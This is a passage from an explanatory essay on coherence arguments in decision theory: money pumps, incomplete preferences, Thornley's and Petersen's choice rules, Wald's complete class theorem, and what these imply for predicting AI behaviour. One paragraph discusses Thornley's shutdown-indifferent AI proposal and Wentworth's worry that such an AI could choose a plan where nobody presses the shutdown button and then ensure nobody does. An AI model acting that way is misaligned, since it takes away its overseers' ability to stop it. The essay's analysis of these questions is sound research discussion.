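Ann doesn't have this problem, because if she plans to keep the egg and $2, she never has to turn down anything she prefers. Gustafsson calls it the Conservative Approach when you follow the plan you have adopted as long as you don't prefer to depart from it. He grants that this approach would block his pump for completeness if rationality required it, but he can't see what would be irrational about departing from the plan. When Ann gets the fourth offer, she can no longer have the album with the dollar, and he thinks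 that what she could have had earlier is a sunk cost.

Ann might answer that, for her, getting only the album after refusing a better offer is a different and worse outcome than getting only the album without having refused one. Gustafsson thinks it would be irrational to care about the refusal for its own sake, and like Broome, he counts outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference.

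These are good objections to the claim that rationality *requires* Ann to stick to her plan, but they matter less for predicting what an AI will do. An AI that reliably keeps to its plans will not lose the dollar, whether or not rationality requires it to keep to them. Gustafsson could still call it irrational for making the first trade in Chang's pump, since his argument for precaution doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do next. But if the AI knows that it will keep the album, it is hard to see what it needs to take precautions against.

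### Thornley's policy

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a simple policy for agents with incomplete preferences, which is never to choose an option if they have already turned down one they strictly prefer.

In Chang's pump, Ann may give up the egg and the dollar for the album, but she can't then take the egg alone. In Gustafsson's pump, she won't accept the egg alone at the second offer, because she has turned down the egg with $1. If she refuses the third offer, she won't accept the album alone at the fourth. Refusing the first offer therefore leaves her with either the egg and $2 or the album and $1. Neither is worse than the egg and $1, and she prefers the egg and $2 to the egg and $1, so taking the precaution now means refusing the first offer.

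Thornley also proves that, under certain assumptions, the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent can take A, or give it up for a later choice between B and C.

1. The agent can foresee its later choice, so it gives up A only if at least one of B and C is not worse than A.
2. Suppose the policy then makes it act against a preference. For example, the policy rules out B because the agent prefers A to B, and so requires it to choose C, although it prefers B to C.
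3. Since A ≻ B and B ≻ C, transitivity gives A ≻ C.
4. So B and C are both worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

The reasoning extends to longer series of choices. It assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and can work backwards from its later choices.

The proof needs these assumptions. Suppose the pizza customer turns down onion for a choice between pineapple and mushroom. The policy rules out pineapple because she prefers onion to it, so she has to take mushroom, though she likes it less than pineapple. This can happen because her preferences are circular. Or suppose Ann gives up the egg and the dollar for the album, and then unexpectedly has to exchange the album for either the egg or nothing. Both are worse than what she gave up, so the policy forbids both. Thornley answers that in cases of ignorance, we can blame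 the loss on what the agent didn't know, and it need not reveal a defect in the agent's preferences.

### Petersen's theorems

Thornley's proof assumes transitivity, but Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes completeness. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences don't have to be complete and therefore don't have to be transitive. He thinks a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, is enough. It requires that if X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, then the agent doesn't strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁.

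Bradley proposes a rule called Strong Maximality for choosing with such preferences. The agent first eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until no more drop out. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has a preference gap between X and Z. This pattern violates transitivity but satisfies Suzumura's condition. The rule eliminates Y because X is better, then Z because it is as good as Y, and leaves X.

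Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) adapts this rule to series of choices. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may follow a plan if:

- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among those available at the time of choosing; and
- (b) no acceptable plan strictly dominated it at an earlier point.

Suppose Ann has exchanged the egg and the dollar for the album. She can now keep the album or exchange it for the egg, and both options satisfy (a). But exchanging it violates (b), because at the start she could have kept the egg and the dollar, so she keeps the album. The rule never makes an agent choose against its preferences, because (b) only applies to choices between plans that are already acceptable under (a).

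Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no money pump can force it into a loss. It is opportunistic if it also never takes a sure loss, or misses a sure gain, that its preferences merely permit. An agent that meets both conditions is invulnerable. The main results, all for agents that satisfy Suzumura's condition, are:

- An agent that considers only its current choice and uses Strong Maximality is unexploitable, as long as nothing in the decision tree depends on chance.
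- An agent that looks ahead, chooses a plan by Dynamic Strong Maximality and reconsiders at every step is also opportunistic. It can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others. A version of this result holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- An agent that works backwards from its later choices is opportunistic if it uses Dynamic Strong Maximality, with or without that restriction on probabilities. If it uses only Strong Maximality, it may not be.

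Petersen also considers agents that choose a plan at the start and carry it out whatever they later prefer. They avoid dominated plans by construction.

The result about agents that consider only their current choice doesn't contradict Gustafsson's forcing money pump. At the first of his four offers, a short-sighted agent just compares the egg and $2 with the egg and $1, and refuses to pay. Ann pays because she takes precautions against her own later choices. The failure of Strong Maximality for agents that work backwards fits Gustafsson's argument better. To protect itself, an agent with gaps in its preferences needs to consider both its later choices and what it has already passed up. But under Decision-Tree Separability, what it has passed up can't affect which options are rational.

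### The argument from subagents

John Wentworth once thought that gaps in an agent's preferences were harmless. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he described an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, but nobody can exploit it. He suggested thinking of such a system as a committee of utility maximizers that accepts a trade only if every member approves. He was trying to understand financial markets, which seemed to him to avoid exploitation without having a utility function of their own.

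Wentworth changed his mind after someone he calls Nate (apparently Nate Soares, another alignment researcher) argued that the members of a committee can make agreements with each other. Wentworth's model had allowed only direct trades. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) conclude that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy.

Their example is a pizza that the two of them, John and David, have to share. Their utilities are:

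| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get several chances to exchange their pizza for another, chosen at random, and either can veto an exchange. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They have a gap between mushroom and anchovy, because John would veto exchanging mushroom for anchovy and David would veto the reverse. They also have a gap between anchovy and pepperoni. The pattern is the same as in Chang's pump, with mushroom as the egg, pepperoni as the egg with a dollar, and anchovy as the album.

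Before trading starts, John could agree not to veto exchanging mushroom for anchovy if David agrees not to veto exchanging anchovy for pepperoni. But David may lose out if anchovy-for-pepperoni offers are much more common than mushroom-for-anchovy offers. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the agreement random.

Suppose that, out of every 50 evenings, they start with mushroom and get an offer of anchovy on 10, and start with anchovy and get an offer of pepperoni on 40. (These frequencies are only for illustration.) The table shows what they would eat on average, and the total utility for each of them:

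| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 0 | 130 | 60 |
| Both always give way | 0 | 10 | 40 | 110 | 130 |
| John always gives way; David does with probability ¼ | 0 | 40 | 10 | 140 | 70 |

If both always give way, David is worse off than with no agreement. But suppose they draw lots at the start, with a one-in-four chance that David must give up his veto on pepperoni. John's concession then adds 10 evenings of anchovy and David's removes 10 on average, so anchovy is as common as before. The overall effect is to replace 10 evenings of mushroom with 10 of pepperoni, which leaves both men better off.

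Adding John's utility to twice David's shows how this turns the pair into a single utility maximizer. On this scale, mushroom scores 4, anchovy and pepperoni both score 7, and sausage scores 12. The random agreement gives the highest possible total, 350, compared with 320 for no agreement. Anchovy and pepperoni are tied, so it doesn't matter how the draw comes out.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. They say one can always adjust the probabilities so that the third option stays as likely as before and the better option partly replaces the worse one. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the agent has an incentive to commit to filling in the gaps.

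They present this as an intuitive argument that others might make rigorous, and list several difficulties. John and David think far ahead when they make the agreement, but consider only the current exchange when they trade. The two also need the same beliefs about which offers are likely, and their bargaining could break down. One commenter added that some exchanges cannot be reversed. If nobody can offer the pair pepperoni for anchovy, David has nothing to concede.

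### Is the agreement necessary?

Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that John and David do badly because of how they use their vetoes. He proposed the Caprice Rule instead, under which an agent rejects a series of trades if another available series is at least as good according to all its utility functions and better according to at least one. The agent then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining series.

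Suppose John and David have mushroom and know they can exchange it for anchovy and then exchange the anchovy for pepperoni. Under the Caprice Rule, they won't stay with mushroom, because they both prefer pepperoni to it, and they need no agreement to make the exchanges. If they don't know the second exchange will be available, they may stay with mushroom and miss out on pepperoni. But Thornley argues that they then have no reason to change their preferences, since they don't know they have lost anything.

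Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead without knowing exactly which trades it will get. He suspected the Caprice Rule seems to work because small decision trees leave out most of what could happen in the real world. Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain trade as a lottery. For example, if John and David think there is a 50% chance of being offered pepperoni, then taking anchovy and accepting any such offer gives them equal chances of pepperoni and anchovy, a lottery they can compare with mushroom.

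They may have a gap here too. Suppose Ann has the egg and can exchange it for the album, with a 10% chance that she could then exchange the album for the egg and a dollar. If she would accept that second exchange, making the first is worth 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 101 = 64.1 on her first utility function and 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 61 = 96.1 on her second. Keeping the egg is worth 100 and 60. Neither choice is better on both functions, so she may keep the egg, and she will miss a dollar if the second offer would have come. But an expected-utility maximizer with only Ann's first function would also keep the egg and miss the same dollar. The loss comes from not knowing the future and doesn't show that she should fill in her gaps.

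Thornley accepts a narrower version of the argument. Someone designing a short-sighted agent might look ahead for it and find that it would do better if its preferences were complete. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or a training process could have the same effect as such a designer. Thornley thinks this result is interesting but differs from the traditional coherence argument, in which the agent itself would see that it had to maximize expected utility to avoid losses. He adds that a human designer could decide to leave the agent's preferences incomplete.

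John and David could also apply the Caprice Rule to all 50 evenings at once. They would then reject the plan of always using their vetoes, because the random agreement is better for both of them. The rule therefore gets them the same improvement as the agreement, but it may do so by making them behave as though they had made that agreement.

### Whether the policy fills in the gaps

An agent might avoid money pumps by following a policy like Thornley's, but after enough choices behave exactly like an agent with complete preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this the trammelling concern. The policy would then be a weak defence of incomplete preferences. Gustafsson similarly argues that if agents have to revise their preferences to escape exploitation, their original preferences still seem irrational.

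To see how trammelling could happen, suppose Ann gives up the egg and a dollar for the album, and someone then offers her the egg for the album every day. Under Thornley's policy she refuses every time, as she would if she preferred the album. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suggested that the Caprice Rule adds a new preference each time an agent makes a choice it had no preference about. Thornley agreed that the agent would move towards complete preferences, but said it would first have to choose from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. He also acknowledged that an agent following the rule would be indifferent to filling in the gaps in its preferences in advance, and that he hadn't found a way around this.

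Petersen thinks the objection confuses what an agent chooses with what it has to choose. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there. But it could have set off towards the water instead, and we wouldn't say that it acquired a preference for hay on the way. Similarly, an agent that understands its decision tree can choose any of several acceptable plans at the start, and its later choices are predictable only because they carry out that plan. Petersen notes that this is a conceptual argument and not one of the theorems.

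In a comment on the essay, Wentworth objected that this makes all the trammelling happen at the first moment, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He said that for purposes such as making an AI safe to shut down, he cares about what the agent does, not what else it would have been permitted to do.

Wentworth seems right that once the agent has picked a plan, an observer who saw only how it carried out that plan could always describe it as maximizing a weighted average of its utility functions. Suppose the agent has two utility functions and can randomize between plans. If no other plan does better on one function without doing worse on the other, the chosen plan scores highest on some weighted average of the two. For John and David's random agreement, that average gives David's utility twice as much weight as John's.

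But the agent hasn't become an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, because the weights depend on which plan it happened to pick. If a hundred copies of Ann each chose between the egg and the album for the first time, some would take the egg and others the album. If we added a dollar to the egg and repeated the experiment with new copies, some would still take the album, whereas copies of an indifferent agent would all take the egg. So the policy preserves Ann's gap, even though each copy may behave afterwards as if it had none. We could therefore know everything about Ann's preferences and still not know which utility function her behaviour would come to fit.

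Thornley cares about this issue because he wants to use preference gaps to make AI safer. He proposes building an AI that has no preference between trajectories in which it shuts down at different times, so that it won't spend resources on causing or preventing its own shutdown. Wentworth worries that such an AI might pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, then make sure that nobody does. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to prevent this. Thornley's proposal also includes rules for choosing between lotteries, and the gaps are meant to leave the AI with nothing to gain by making one shutdown time more likely than another.

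Petersen's formal results on trammelling concern agents that come across possibilities they had never considered. For example, an agent may think it has reached the end of a decision tree and then discover another choice. If the new choices contain no new outcomes, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among the outcomes that were acceptable at first. If they do, it may have to choose one option over another despite a preferential gap between them, because it earlier turned down something it prefers to one of them.

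Petersen proves that this has a limit. Suppose the outcomes can be divided into classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but never two from different classes. If its preferences are transitive and nothing depends on chance, the agent can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. With two classes, for example, it can always choose arbitrarily between the best outcome in one and the best in the other.

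This fits an AI that has no preference between any outcome in which it shuts down early and any in which it shuts down late, but it doesn't fit Ann. She can compare the egg with the egg and $41, and she prefers the egg and $41 to the album, so all three would have to belong to the same class. But she can't compare the egg with the album. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that her gap would persist through a long series of unexpected trades. Most everyday gaps are probably like hers, since people usually prefer one option once it is improved enough.

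## Whether any theorem shows that incoherent agents lose

Money pumps are philosophical arguments, and each relies on assumptions that someone could reject. Many writers on AI have made the stronger claim that mathematicians have proved agents lose out unless they maximize expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley quotes one summary that any system either acts like an expected-utility maximizer "under some probabilistic model" or throws away resources. Thornley examined the theorems that people cite for this claim and concluded in February 2023 that none of them proves it.

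The theorem he was looking for would show that agents whose preferences can't be represented by a utility function risk pursuing dominated strategies. He explained in the comments that he would count an agent as at risk if it pursued a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation, even if that situation never came up.

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* lists four results: the von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem, Cox's theorem, Wald's complete class theorem and Dutch book arguments. Thornley also considers the theorems of Savage and of Bolker and Jeffrey. The von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem contains no claim about loss.

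### Theorems about preferences and theorems about beliefs

Savage's theorem is also a representation theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given, whereas Savage derives them from the agent's preferences. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, 30 of them red, and an agent would be just as happy to get $10 if it rains tomorrow as to get $10 if we draw a red ball. If the agent thinks we are equally likely to draw any of the balls, its probability for rain must be 0.3. Savage's first axiom is that preferences are complete and transitive.

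Bolker and Jeffrey's theorem does something similar for preferences between propositions, including propositions about what the agent itself will do. An agent that would rather learn that it has won a car than a bicycle has to rank the news that it has won one or the other between the two. This theorem assumes a complete and transitive ranking too. If an agent violates the axioms, the representation isn't available, but neither theorem implies that the agent will lose anything.

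Cox's theorem is about beliefs, not preferences. It assumes that degrees of belief are numbers that obey certain rules, for instance that your confidence in a claim determines your confidence in its negation. It concludes that we can rescale these numbers to follow the laws of probability. Something that had beliefs but didn't want anything could satisfy Cox's assumptions, and it would have nothing to lose if it violated them.

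Dutch book arguments do involve loss. Suppose a gambler is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. She thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather.

Another Dutch book argument concerns how people change their minds. Suppose the gambler thinks there is a 50% chance that the morning will be cloudy, and a 40% chance that it will be cloudy and then rain. If she sees clouds, her confidence in rain should become 0.4/0.5, or 80%, but it would become only 60%. The night before, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if it rains, and promises a refund if the morning is clear. He also bets her 10 cents at even odds that it will be clear. If it is clear, she gets her refund but loses the 10-cent bet.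 If it is cloudy, she wins the bet but sells the ticket back for 60 cents, which she now considers fair, so she still loses 10 cents overall.

Thornley objects that Dutch book arguments constrain only the gambler's beliefs. They assume that she wants money and will bet at the odds her beliefs suggest. Someone with coherent probabilities could still have cyclic preferences among pizzas, or incomplete preferences between an egg and an album.

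### The complete class theorem

Wald's theorem is the best candidate for showing that incoherent agents lose, because it connects expected utility with dominated strategies. Yudkowsky gives it as the real argument behind his demonstrations.

Suppose a doctor has patients with either a bacterial or a viral infection. She can give an antibiotic or wait, and she has a test for bacteria that is right 80% of the time. She scores a result as 10 if she treats a bacterial infection or waits out a viral one. She scores it as 6 if she gives the antibiotic for a virus, because of the side effects, and as 0 if she leaves a bacterial infection untreated. She has four possible rules, with these average scores:

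| Rule | If the infection is bacterial | If the infection is viral |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 10 | 6 |
| Always wait | 0 | 10 |
| Treat if the test is positive | 8 | 9.2 |
| Treat if the test is negative | 2 | 6.8 |

Treating only when the test is negative is a dominated rule, since treating only when it is positive scores higher for both infections. It therefore can't be the best rule, however likely the doctor thinks each infection is. Of the other three rules, always waiting is best if the chance of a bacterial infection is below about 9%, following the test is best between about 9% and 62%, and always treating is best above that.

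The complete class theorem generalizes this. In Thornley's statement of it, no other policy dominates an agent's policy if and only if the agent's policy maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances some chance. (In this simple form, it holds when there are finitely many circumstances and actions.)

The theorem also has to allow the agent to randomize. Suppose the doctor can get a weaker drug that scores 9 against bacteria and 7.2 against a virus. No rule without randomization dominates giving it to everyone. But if she tossed a coin to choose between always giving the antibiotic and following the test, she would average 9 and 7.6, which is as good for bacterial infections and better for viral ones. No probability of bacterial infection makes giving everyone the weaker drug the best rule.

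We can see why the theorem is true by plotting each rule as a point on a graph, with its score for bacterial infections on one axis and for viral infections on the other. Randomizing between rules fills in the space between the points. If no available rule dominates the doctor's, we can draw a straight line through her point with all the available rules on or below it. The slope of the line gives the probabilities for which her rule is best. With more than two states, the line becomes a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions.

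The doctor had utilities before we applied the theorem, and we could not have plotted anything without those scores. The theorem gives her probabilities, but it assumes that she can score every result on a single scale, which requires complete and transitive preferences. The averages in the table also assume that she already weighs results by their chances when she knows them.

Thornley showed in the comments where the proof breaks down for an agent with a preferential gap. The agent's preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function represents them. Without one, we can't describe the agent's policy as a list of numbers, so we have no point to draw the line through and can't derive probabilities.

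### Omohundro's derivation

Omohundro claimed to derive the von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". That would have been the theorem Thornley was looking for, but Thornley thinks Omohundro made two mistakes.

The first is to ignore completeness. According to Thornley, this led Omohundro to confuse having no circular preferences with having transitive ones, and to think that any transitive set of preferences ranks every option. Ann, for example, prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and has a gap between the album and each of them. Her preferences are transitive and contain no circle. Assigning 1 to the egg, 2 to the egg with a dollar and 3 to the album contradicts none of her preferences, but it wrongly implies that she prefers the album.

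Omohundro also left out the continuity axiom. He presented his argument about known chances as a simpler version of one that Green published in 1987. But Thornley points out that Green assumed every axiom except independence, and claimed to offer "only a qualified bolstering" of the argument for independence.

Omitting continuity leaves room for a counterexample to the whole claim. Suppose a bodyguard cares above all about keeping his client alive. He considers money only when comparing plans that give the client the same chance of survival, and then he prefers the plan that makes him more on average. His preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence, but he would refuse to take any extra risk with his client's life for a dollar. No utility function fits these preferences, because as the risk gets closer to zero, the expected utility of taking it gets closer to the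 utility of having a living client and an extra dollar, so at some point it must exceed the utility of having a living client alone.

Yet the bodyguard never pursues a dominated strategy. He would rank another plan higher if it gave his client a better chance of survival, or at least the same chance and more pay for himself. The plan he ranks highest at the start remains the best way to continue at every later step, so he has no reason to abandon it. An observer who saw him make a limited number of choices might mistakenly think he gave the client's life an enormous utility.

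### Yudkowsky's attempt to supply the missing axioms

Yudkowsky replied that Thornley didn't seem to realize that representation theorems and coherence theorems are different. He then offered to complete the argument. If someone's preferences are circular, he would charge her a penny for each trade around the circle. If she can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a circle, and he didn't expect her to object because she has no preference either way. He claimed that these two arguments and the complete class theorem together produce at least one coherence theorem, which would make Thornley's title false.

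Thornley answered that an agent following his policy would refuse any swap that left it with something worse than an option it had already turned down. He also pointed out that the penny trades rule out only circular preferences. An agent could prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C. Its preferences would then be neither circular nor transitive.

One commenter tried to exploit an agent of this kind. The agent first chooses between A and C, and might take C. It then pays a penny to exchange C for B and another to exchange B for A. It ends up with A, but has two cents less than if it had taken A at the start. Thornley replied that an agent that can think ahead would foresee this and choose A first.

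The commenter then supposed that taking A at the start costs a penny. The agent will pay it to avoid paying two later. But if there were no later trades and A were free, it might have taken C, so it is apparently paying to have fewer options. Thornley found this weird and was inclined to call it irrational, but he noted that it isn't a dominated strategy, because the agent doesn't prefer any option it could have had to the one it ends up with. He had also become less confident that we should assume an AI knows its trades in advance. Without that assumption the original money pump seems to work, so there may be some reason to expect transitive preferences.

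Yudkowsky insisted that domination matters, "not representability at all". He compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, so it isn't an example of incomplete preferences. Yudkowsky asked him to describe what an agent with incomplete preferences would do in a couple of situations, to see whether it was incoherent without being dominated. Thornley asked what Yudkowsky meant by "incoherent", and they didn't settle the matter.

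Suppose Ann would choose the egg over the album, but would choose the album over the egg with a dollar. No utility function over these three outcomes fits both choices and her preference for the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. Neither choice gives her something she likes less than what she passed up.

But suppose she knows that a fair coin will determine which of these choices she gets. Her plan gives her equal chances of the egg and the album. Choosing the other way in each case would give her equal chances of the album and the egg with a dollar. Both of her utility functions give this second plan an expected utility of 80.5, compared with 80 for the first. This partly supports Yudkowsky's suspicion, because Ann's choices are harmless individually but together make a plan that is worse by her own standards.

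She can avoid this by applying the Caprice Rule, which Thornley proposed later, to her whole plan. If she knows the probabilities and can randomize, her plan then maximizes some weighted average of her two utility functions, as with John and David's agreement. The proof is a version of Wald's, with her two utility functions in place of the doctor's two infections.

This result shows that even an agent with gaps in its preferences will maximize expected utility if it avoids dominated strategies. But the result doesn't remove Ann's gaps, and it relies on most of the other axioms because it assumes that her preferences come from a set of utility functions.

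### Shah's small theorem

Shah replied to Thornley with a theorem of his own. Let A(x, y) be the amount of money an agent would pay to move from world x to world y, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to move. Suppose nobody can money-pump the agent, meaning that there is no route from a world back to itself on which the amounts add up to more than zero. Then:

If A(x, y) > 0 and A(y, z) > 0, then A(z, x) < 0.

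The proof is that if A(z, x) were zero or more, the three amounts on the route from x to y to z and back to x would add up to more than zero, making the route a money pump. For example, a customer who will pay three cents to exchange mushroom pizza for pineapple, and two cents to exchange pineapple for onion, must want at least five cents to take the mushroom back.

Shah called this a "fairly boring" theorem and listed its assumptions. One is that the agent's prices don't change over time. He thought completeness was also implicit, since every pair of worlds has a price, but he may have conceded too much there. Suppose Ann trades only when she gets something she prefers. She would then want a little over $40 to exchange the egg for the album, and the same to exchange the album for the egg. Each pair has its prices and nobody can money-pump her, but her preferences still have a gap. For a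 utility function to fit, the price of going from one world to another must be exactly the negative of the price of going back, and the absence of money pumps doesn't guarantee that.

Thornley accepted that Shah had proved a theorem and was happy for people to call it a coherence theorem. But the theorem shows only that an agent with circular preferences is liable to lose, which is much weaker than the claim Thornley was disputing.

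### Whether a summary has to list every assumption

Much of the remaining disagreement was about words. Thornley had said that we can prove theorems without substantive assumptions, whereas money-pump arguments need them. Shah objected that theorems have assumptions too, since they typically take the form "Suppose X, then Y". Thornley replied that X is an antecedent, and that we can prove that if James is a bachelor then James is unmarried without assuming that James is a bachelor. The distinction is fair, but it means that any theorem that depends on completeness has to include completeness in its statement.

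Shah thought that translating mathematics into English always loses some information, so an author has to decide which parts the audience needs. He would have been much more sympathetic if Thornley had just advised researchers to highlight the completeness axiom. He himself would advise them to highlight the assumption that the AI has goals or preferences at all.

Another commenter compared Thornley's title to "There are no voting impossibility theorems". Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Some voting methods don't fit his assumptions, but the commenter thought it would be strange to conclude that his theorem doesn't exist, or to accuse everyone who mentions it of an error. Someone else replied that the exceptions matter to anyone who thinks the theorem shows that all elections must be badly flawed. Arrow's theorem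 doesn't apply to approval voting, for example, because voters don't rank the candidates.

The title seems too strong if "coherence theorem" has the loose meaning it has on Arbital, where the penalty for incoherence can be almost anything. But Thornley's substantive point holds under that definition too. He told one critic that if the term also covers the von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem, coherence theorems exist but don't support the conclusion that advanced AI will maximize expected utility. A summary can't safely omit completeness, because it is the axiom that critics are most likely to reject. Thornley also doubted that the writers he quoted had merely been brief. If they had meant the complete class theorem, a few extra words about complete and transitive preferences would have been enough, and they probably wouldn't have cited Cox or Savage.

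By the end of their exchange, Shah thought he and Thornley agreed about the facts. Both accept that no theorem has the form Thornley was looking for, but that one does exist if we also assume the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Both also accept that coherence theorems can't establish that AI is dangerous without a separate argument that it will be goal-directed, and Shah thinks there are plausible arguments for this. They still disagreed about whether people had been making a serious mistake and whether Thornley was the first to point it out.

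### Wentworth's theorem about final states

John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) proves a result that doesn't involve trades or exploiters. In its model, an agent moves through a series of states, and at each step the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. Only the final state has value.

Suppose a traveller can move freely between San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley every hour until midnight, and only his location at midnight matters. His policy is to stay wherever he is. If he starts in San Francisco, he ends up there when he could have been in San Jose or Berkeley, so his policy can be optimal only if San Francisco is at least as good as both. The same reasoning applies if he starts in either of the other cities. His policy is therefore optimal only if all three cities are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal.

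Now suppose he stays put when he is in San Francisco or San Jose but always leaves Berkeley for San Francisco. This policy is optimal if the first two cities are worth 1 and Berkeley is worth 0, so we can say that he is avoiding Berkeley.

Wentworth proves the general result by working backwards from the end. The value of a state at time t is the highest value among the states the agent can reach at the next step:

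V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), over all states S′ reachable from S in one step.

An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value available. If a policy sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A at the same time step, then A and B must have equal values at that time, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. Equality is transitive, so if these equalities link all the final states together, the policy is optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. Otherwise, we can always find unequal values for which the policy is optimal.

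So if the final states have unequal values, a policy like staying put must, from at least one starting point, lead to a worse state than the agent could have reached. Wentworth uses this to answer the objection that nobody will try to money-pump an AI, since the traveller can end up in a worse city without an opponent.

The most important assumption is that nothing before the end has any value. Wentworth points out that if we can choose rewards for earlier steps, any policy is optimal for some rewards that aren't all equal, as in Shah's construction, and concludes that coherence is a substantial requirement when an agent is trying to influence something long after its decisions. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* thought the theorem looked right, but asked whether it already assumes that outcomes have utilities the agent is trying to maximize, and why we should expect it to constrain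 a superintelligence.

The theorem also leaves out uncertainty, which Wentworth considers the main reason to call it a toy. If the agent doesn't know which state it is in, the proof fails completely, and the theorem doesn't establish anything about the agent's probabilities. He expects other features to carry over to more realistic cases. The result extends easily to approximately optimal agents, for which inconsistent choices between two states imply that the states' values are close instead of equal.

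This theorem also assumes completeness, because it gives every final state a single value. Suppose Ann's final states are the egg, the egg with a dollar, and the album. From one starting point she takes the egg over the album, from another she takes the album over the egg with a dollar, and from a third she takes the egg with a dollar over the egg. Her policy is optimal only if all three have the same value. But she isn't indifferent between the egg and the egg with a dollar, and she never ends up with something she likes less than another option she had. Her plan might still be worse than another she could have followed, as in the case of the coin, but showing that would require the odds of each starting point, which the theorem doesn't include.

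Wentworth answers that coherence is about revealed preferences, which a system usually has even if we also describe it as having preferences of another kind. This position is consistent, but it changes what the theorem establishes. An agent whose choices count as inconsistent under the theorem has not necessarily lost anything by its own standards.

### Which theorem exists

Wald's theorem shows that if an agent can score every outcome on a single scale, and no available policy dominates the one it follows, then its policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. Anyone who uses the theorem to predict how an AI will behave needs another reason to think that the AI will have such a scale.

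No theorem shows that an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximizer to avoid dominated strategies. Thornley believes the claim itself is provably false, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid these strategies by following his policy. Someone who doubts that the policy works in every situation can use the bodyguard as a counterexample instead, since the bodyguard ranks every pair of options and still has no utility function.

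## From rules of rationality to predictions about AI

An AI could turn out to maximize expected utility even if it could have avoided losses without doing so. Whether it will depends on how people build it and on what incoherence would cost it in practice. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the prediction into three claims:

1. For each of the four axioms, some series of trades would bring a guaranteed loss to an agent that violates it.
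2. Advanced AI will not be open to such trades.
3. If we know that an AI behaves as though it maximized expected utility, we can make useful predictions about what it will do.

Bales uses "preference" to mean what an AI would be disposed to choose, so he is asking only whether expected utility is a good model of its behaviour. He thinks all three claims are false, or at least unsupported, but that a weaker version of each may hold.

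### Paying a penny to avoid any risk

According to Bales, the first claim fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an AI prefers A to B and B to C, and would rather have B for certain than any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. Suppose also that it would still prefer A to B if A cost a penny. By transitivity, it prefers paying a penny for A to taking any such gamble. It will therefore pay a penny to remove any risk of C, whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion.

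Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the AI gets something for its money, though perhaps very little. He doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid it. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might count suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer, and so treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would then pay a fixed price to remove any chance of that, however small. A swindler might promise it an infinite benefit in return for £100, but the AI would have to consider that he could be lying, and that the money might do more good elsewhere.

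One way to repair the argument is to drop continuity. Some mathematical models of choice don't assume it, and some don't assume completeness either, but these models allow so many patterns of preference that they may not help us predict anything. Another way is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. This seems reasonable for most purposes, since an observer who saw only some of the bodyguard's choices couldn't tell that he violates it.

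Bales also suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purposes, despite Thornley's criticism. He says he wants to model an AI's behaviour, whereas Thornley asks whether an AI will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. Bales doesn't develop this point, and it isn't obvious that the difference answers Thornley's criticism. An AI can have a gap even in its dispositions to choose, if it sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, and still does so after we add a dollar to the egg.

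### Whether incoherence is worth removing

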